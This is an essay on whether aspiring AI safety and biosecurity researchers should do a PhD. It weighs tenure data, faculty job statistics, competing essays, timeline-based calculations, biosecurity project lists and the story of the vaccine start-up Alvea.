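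In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) combined seven sources of data on more than 12,000 American faculty in 15 disciplines. Publication rates rose sharply on the tenure track and peaked just before tenure. Afterwards they stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and fell substantially in fields such as mathematics. Faculty also produced more novel work after tenure, but fewer highly cited papers.

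Age could explain some of that shift. A study of 12.5 million scientists found that older scientists more often combine existing ideas in new ways but write fewer papers that displace earlier work, according to the life-science website Biocompare. However, Tripodi and colleagues compared people at the same career age who received tenure in different years, and also looked at researchers in settings without tenure. The changes followed the tenure year closely, so ageing alone is unlikely to explain them.

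Academic rewards therefore seem to affect how much professors publish and how many risks they take. About two-thirds of the faculty whom Tripodi and colleagues studied added a topic after tenure and a third dropped one, but almost nobody changed direction completely. Perhaps most had been studying what they wanted all along, or years of specialisation had made other work too hard or unappealing. The data don't show which explanation is right. They also leave out people who left before tenure, and don't show whether the novel work was more useful to anyone. In biology, tenure may bring less freedom than people expect, because a PI must still win grants, and the students and postdocs in the group still need papers.

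### How far does publishable work differ from useful work?

As "so" pointed out, leading journals do publish defensive research, such as several papers on biocontainment in *Nature* and *Science*. eca didn't deny that such work does some good, but thought that people trying only to solve the problem could do many times more good with the same money. A project that could appear in a top journal is less neglected because it already attracts researchers who want such a paper. There are also many more possible projects than publishable ones. eca expected a few projects to do far more good than the rest, as in other cost-effectiveness comparisons, so even a slight mismatch between what journals publish and what helps could greatly reduce the good done.

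The strength of this argument depends on how usefulness relates to publishability, as another invented example shows. Suppose one of ten projects would do 100 units of good and the others 5 each, and that three of the ten are publishable. If usefulness has no bearing on publishability, the best project has a 30% chance of being publishable. A researcher who always picks the best publishable project would then average 33.5 units (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5), compared with 100 if they didn't need to publish. But if the best project had an 80% chance of being publishable, the average would be 81. The loss also shrinks if researchers can't tell in advance which project is best.

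Nobody in the exchange had data on how closely the two go together. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours agrees in *Academic research* that PhD students often face a trade-off between the questions they think most useful and those that would best advance their careers. Tripodi and colleagues found that novel work after tenure came with fewer highly cited papers, which suggests a similar tension for professors. But novel work isn't necessarily useful, and a paper may get few citations because it is bad.

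### Who gets a faculty job?

Official US figures support the view that biology and computing are quite different. In 2015, 5.0% of employed PhDs in the life sciences and 20.8% in computing held tenured or tenure-track posts less than three years after their degree, down from 9.0% and 31.5% in 1993 (National Science Board, *Employed SEH doctorate recipients holding tenured and tenure-track appointments at academic institutions*, 2018). Long postdocs in biology account for some of the gap.

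The difference between fields persists later on. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions* covers PhDs working at universities, four-year colleges and medical schools in 2023. Among those who had finished their doctorate less than ten years earlier, 75% in computing had tenure or were on the tenure track, compared with 27% in the life sciences. More than half of these life scientists had jobs to which tenure didn't apply.

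These percentages make computing look easier than it is, because they leave out everyone who went into industry. Dividing the same counts by the totals for all employers in NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers* gives 22% for PhDs of every age in science, engineering and health, and only 25% for those in computing. A computing PhD who doesn't become a professor usually leaves the university, while a biologist often stays on in a temporary post. That fits eca's suggestion that competition from industry makes academic life easier in computer science.

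These figures understate the chances of PhDs who want a faculty job, because they also count the many who never try for one. Kelley's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* reports on a Cornell University study that found many students stop wanting to be professors for reasons other than a shortage of posts. We can't tell from the figures how much better the chances are for those who still want the job.

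bhalperin was also right that some readers start with better odds. Of Princeton's PhDs from 2006 to 2008, 47% had tenured or tenure-track jobs a decade later, according to Ollwerther (2019), in *Grad-Alum Careers, 10 Years Out*. The share was 44% in the natural sciences and 30% in engineering. That is well above the 24% of biomedical graduates who reached such posts after ten years in the study cited earlier, but Princeton's figures cover other sciences too and come from a single, highly selective university. They also count a post at any institution, whereas a reader who needs a large laboratory to develop a countermeasure could get a faculty job and still be unable to do the work.

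## How the advice fits AI safety and biosecurity careers

*How to Do a PhD (in AI Safety)* (Hammond, 2025), a guide for students, repeats part of the discussion beneath eca's post almost word for word and without credit. It includes eca's remark about deluding yourself and the comment that compared popular research to a trade. Hammond, then a PhD student, took most of the guide from other people's advice, much of it through someone else's collection, and didn't think it worth tracing who had written what, so eca's words may have reached the guide second-hand. The Cambridge graduate who sided with Gleave also listed eca's post as worth reading. These examples don't show that many students read the post or changed their plans because of it.

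Hammond also tells students not to let standard academic incentives co-opt them, and suggests a routine to help them resist, which eca does not. Students should write a research agenda that differs from their supervisor's and explains how the work would reduce the risks from AI, then review their progress every three or six months.

Much of the rest of the guide explains how to get noticed through papers, talks, posters and social media. That is compatible with eca's view, provided the student knows what the attention is for. Hammond says little about choosing a programme, and one reader asked how to weigh topic, supervisor, prestige and location when no single programme offers them all. eca's six goods are meant to help with that kind of choice.

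### Two views of an AI safety PhD

Gleave later made a case for the degree with two colleagues, Ortega and McGowan, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. They argue that the field is short of research leads, people who can set a research direction and guide others in pursuing it. They think a PhD trains such people better than most alternatives, though they don't recommend it for most jobs in AI safety.

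Their main argument is that a mentor can give feedback faster than experiments can. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising, and explain why. Over five years, six-month projects would produce ten results, while weekly meetings would give a student about 250 chances to compare judgements with the mentor. The student also learns from other professors, postdocs and senior students, and eventually starts to disagree with the mentor for good reasons.

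*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* argues the opposite. Its writer quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and is less confident that the advice applies elsewhere. The two essays cover all six of eca's goods, though neither uses the list.

| Good | Gleave and colleagues | *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Companies often teach engineering faster and better | Companies and non-profits usually give more frequent feedback |
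| Process | The main reason to go: students learn to generate and judge ideas | Freedom to try ideas builds research taste, but results come slowly |
| Network | Good researchers of every rank can teach judgement | Students often work alone, far from the people who could use their results |
| Credential | Most research leads at industry laboratories seem to have PhDs | Matters little in machine learning, more in governance, and professors need one |
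| Publication | Conference papers help to persuade other machine learning researchers | Good work matters more than a degree, and most papers have no practical effect |
| Urgency | Unattractive if transformative AI arrives within five years | Three to seven years is a long time if AI advances quickly |

The two essays disagree less about feedback than the table suggests. The student who quit complains of getting perhaps one meeting a week, often with a supervisor who isn't an expert in the topic. Gleave and colleagues think most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, so a weekly meeting could be enough if the supervisor knows the subject. Both essays say a great deal depends on the mentor. The feedback Gleave and colleagues value is only a mentor's prediction, which may be wrong.

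They partly agree on whether the research will be useful. Gleave and colleagues concede that a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but does little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. They suggest making up for this with safety conferences, internships and time in a city with many safety researchers. The other essay says that people inside AI companies hear about urgent problems first and can apply their solutions. It says academics are more likely to invent a problem, convince themselves it is important and spend years on it, which is similar to eca's complaint about self-deception. The writer accepts that fundamental research may be worth doing even if nobody uses it straight away.

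The evidence on whether a PhD helps someone become a research lead is weak on both sides. People who win places at good universities might have become leads anyway, and many of today's leads trained when there were fewer alternatives. The student who quit points out that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic, whose teams study how AI models work internally, have no graduate degrees. Their success shows that a PhD isn't essential, but we can't tell from two cases how often people succeed without one.

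One reader of Gleave's essay thought it had missed the most important objection, which is that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. The reader thought almost any other job would be better than working under an adviser who isn't honest and clear. According to the reply, students should avoid such advisers, but their students still learn something. Even a mediocre PhD teaches people to compare results with a baseline, repeat an experiment with different random seeds and report confidence intervals, which AI safety researchers without that training often fail to do.

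Before starting, the student who quit resolved to reconsider the PhD later and to leave if it was no longer right. When the time came, they were unhappy and unproductive, and they no longer believed in the impact of their work. eca advises students to commit in advance to leaving if they find something better, but an advance commitment would also help students whose PhD is no longer right for them.

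### Jobs, fellowships and computing power

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* takes a middle position. It calls a PhD practically the default for people who want to become research leads, and says the vast majority of leads have one, but many other technical jobs don't require it. People can also become leads by starting as contributors, who carry out research that others direct, and the two roles are becoming less distinct at some large laboratories.

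According to 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview would-be research engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, if their interests matched. This standard, which doesn't mention a degree, is a test of Skill in eca's terms. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says degrees matter more for competitive posts, but impressive papers can serve the same purpose. Publication can therefore partly replace Credential, much as eca said of software and AI.

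The DeepMind test may already be dated. Because AI can already write code and help with substantial parts of research, *PhD Resources*, a guide to doctoral study in AI with advice for 2026, tells students to use these tools aggressively and not to settle for small improvements to existing models. These tools make a PhD spent mostly learning to implement other people's ideas less valuable, but they increase the value of Process, especially research taste, for as long as people choose the problems.

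A PhD can also be a fallback. The student who quit says that places in middling to good programmes are often easier to get than jobs in AI safety, and may come with years of stable employment and a visa. A safety-minded student might also take a place from someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation would probably have hired someone else who cared about it. However, the programmes that are easiest to get into may be the least useful. 80,000 Hours says that getting into a top-20 machine learning programme probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Gleave and colleagues think an engineering job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

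*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written for students who wanted to start in autumn 2025, recommends that junior safety researchers without firm plans apply, because applying takes fairly little effort and people can leave a PhD if something better comes up. This is consistent with eca's warning about people who start a doctorate to keep every option open, since applicants can still decide what they want before accepting an offer.

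Fellowships offer a shorter way to try research, and their funding is growing. Kairos, which runs a mentored research programme called SPAR, has announced $50 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for two years of work. But *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, whose writer has helped to launch nearly three mentored research programmes, says that mentors' time is the biggest constraint on any of them. The writer thinks 20 to 30 minutes of a mentor's time a week can decide whether someone changes career. That is at or below the minimum Gleave and colleagues suggest for learning to lead research, so a fellowship may be a better test of whether to do a PhD than a replacement for one.

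Computing power is missing from eca's six goods, perhaps because eca was thinking mainly of biology. University researchers usually have much less of it than AI companies, and they can't examine the inner workings of the most advanced closed models. Someone in the discussion under *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* called this "a medium-sized deal". Academics can often test an idea on a small model of around seven billion parameters, but then they need someone with more computing power to like the result enough to try it at scale. The shortage is less of a problem for work on interpretability, benchmarks, attempts to make models misbehave, and theory. Still, one former student regularly abandoned ideas that seemed to need too much computing power. A student can treat computing power as a seventh good when comparing laboratories, or follow eca's advice to work backwards from the problem and see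 whether the project needs it.

### How many years are left?

Gleave and colleagues estimate that learning to lead research takes about five years. That leaves a graduate about five years to use the training if transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes society, is ten years away, and no time if it is five years away.

eca's view of urgency makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. In the argument about faculty careers, eca offered to trade work hours 15 years away for hours now at about two to one. If the value of work falls steadily over time, that is a discount rate of about 4.7% a year, since 1.047 multiplied by itself 15 times is about 2.

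The calculation that follows is not eca's. Suppose two equally able people care about the same problem. One starts direct work now and continues at a constant rate. The other spends five years on a PhD that does no direct good, then works more productively than the first. The horizon is the date after which work counts for nothing, because the catastrophe has happened, someone has solved the problem, or AI does the work.

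With a 15-year horizon, the first person's work is worth 10.82 years of work done today. The first five years account for 4.46 of that and the last ten for 6.36. The PhD graduate must be 10.82/6.36, or about 1.7, times as productive to catch up. A student who spends half the PhD on direct work does the equivalent of 2.23 years of work in that time, and then needs to be only (10.82 − 2.23)/6.36, or about 1.35, times as productive.

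| Horizon | Five-year PhD, no direct work | Five-year PhD, half-time direct work | Three-year PhD, no direct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 3.0 times | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 years | 2.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 15 years | 1.7 times | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |

The horizon has a much larger effect than the discount. Without any discount, the five-year PhD would still have to make someone 2.7 times as productive with an eight-year horizon, and 1.5 times with a 15-year one. The table also supports eca's advice to keep a PhD short. A three-year doctorate with an eight-year horizon needs about the same improvement as a five-year doctorate with a 15-year one.

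These numbers depend on their assumptions. People doing direct work also learn, so a PhD has to improve someone's later work by more to justify the time it takes. On the other hand, someone who can't get a useful job now loses less by studying, and a student who leaves when a better opportunity appears doesn't give up all five years. The most uncertain number is how much a PhD improves someone's work. It might make no difference to a good engineer, but multiply the impact of someone who could set a research direction and never would without the PhD.

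80,000 Hours says the choice of whether to do a PhD "doesn't depend (much) on timelines", partly because roles differ so much in impact that a job that suits someone well could easily make up for a delay. Students can also do useful work during the degree and drop out if AI advances faster than they expected. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that transformative AI will arrive by the end of the 2030s, which would give someone starting in 2027 up to 13 years. But if it were eight years away, even a student who spent half their time on direct work during the degree would have to double their later productivity to make up for the delay, so the timeline would matter a good deal.

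The right planning horizon depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development, which nobody can be sure of. 80,000 Hours says it is highly uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive. According to *PhD Resources*, doctoral training now takes place alongside AI agents and efforts at recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

Someone who expects those efforts to succeed soon has reason to use the top row of the table, or an even shorter horizon. But faster AI progress could also make a graduate's later work more valuable, if one person with good research taste can direct many AI systems. That would make a PhD more useful, until AI becomes better than people at choosing problems too.

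### Does biosecurity need more biologists?

It is also unclear which skills a biosecurity student should acquire. In *Concrete biosecurity projects (some of which could be big)*, Snyder-Beattie and Alley (2022) listed work that they thought could reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe. Lizka's (2022) reading list, *Intro to biosecurity*, credits the post to the forum accounts ASB and eca, so the post shows what eca thought the field needed less than a year after *How to PhD*.

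Much of the work on Snyder-Beattie and Alley's list of biosecurity projects is engineering and organisation. One project would collect samples from travellers and sequence all the genetic material in them to catch unknown pathogens early. Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought the right team could do this for less than $50 million a year with technology that almost exists already. Another would design protective suits cheap and comfortable enough for the US government to stockpile 100 million of them. The list also includes better ways to sterilise air and surfaces, and refuges where some people would always be in quarantine.

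The pair wrote that executive talent might be the biggest constraint, and that many of the most promising projects were not limited by a shortage of biological expertise. They advised technically minded people to consider training in other kinds of engineering. For students ranking eca's goods, this makes Skill in biology less valuable than it might seem. The pair's view also favours would-be organisers like Kevin.

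Anita's plan looks riskier because Snyder-Beattie and Alley weren't ready to recommend medical countermeasures like hers as a general focus for large projects, partly because some could speed up dangerous technology. But they saw potential in the area and offered tailored advice to people keen to work on it, so a specialist like Anita might still have a good case for pursuing it.

A Stanford undergraduate complained on the forum that many junior biosecurity jobs were part-time or also open to senior candidates, and that some required a master's degree or PhD. The student doubted that a young person without a PhD could compete for more than five to ten of the entry-level jobs then on offer. The student based this impression on their own search and those of friends, mostly in the United States, and someone who worked on 80,000 Hours' job board questioned whether the field selects so strongly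 for experience. Another post, *Is biosecurity oversaturated*, repeats, as a question, a rumour that some technical jobs attract 50 or more qualified applicants.

*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says almost the opposite. It estimates that only about 160 people work full-time on the worst biological risks, and says that the field is mainly constrained by a lack of people and that running a biosecurity project well doesn't require a biology background. But it admits that the community is geared towards mid-career and senior professionals.

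Both accounts could be true, because a field can have too many applicants for its existing jobs and too few people able to start new organisations. A student who wants to be hired may then need a PhD as a credential, even for work that doesn't require research training. Someone who can raise money and start a project has less reason to finish a PhD first, and new fellowships such as Pivotal's in biodefence let people enter the field without five years of study.

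### Alvea

eca also tried the direct route, as a co-founder of the vaccine company Alvea. It launched in December 2021, when the Omicron variant of COVID-19 was spreading, to develop a DNA vaccine that would keep at room temperature and so be easier to distribute in poorer countries. It began a human trial in under six months. Another co-founder, who later described the company's history on the forum, believed no start-up had ever gone from launch to a clinical trial of a new drug so quickly.

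The early efficacy results were weak, and Alvea stopped developing the vaccine. A second, inhaled candidate relied on technologies that needed more work. Funding then became scarce, and the company tried to sell other biotech firms its ability to speed up trials. In 2023 its executives decided to close it and return the remaining money to investors. Some of the science team moved to a new non-profit, PanLabs.

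The co-founder thought Alvea's most lasting effect might be on its staff. In little more than a year, several people early in their careers had become excellent managers and directors because their work required it. This is the kind of growing up that eca thinks a PhD delays. However, this account comes from someone who helped run the company, and Alvea may have hired people who were unusually ready for responsibility.

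A specialist in making biological drugs argued in the comments that Alvea had shown smart generalists could move very fast, but that it had too few people with long experience of vaccines. Such people would have known that DNA vaccines tend to work poorly, the specialist wrote, and could have expected an updated mRNA vaccine within months. A former colleague replied that the team had known about both problems. It had aimed at countries with little access to mRNA vaccines, and thought a DNA booster might still protect people well enough to be worth testing. Even by this account, the plan depended on specialist knowledge, so a founder who skips the PhD still needs to know, and be able to recruit, people who have it.
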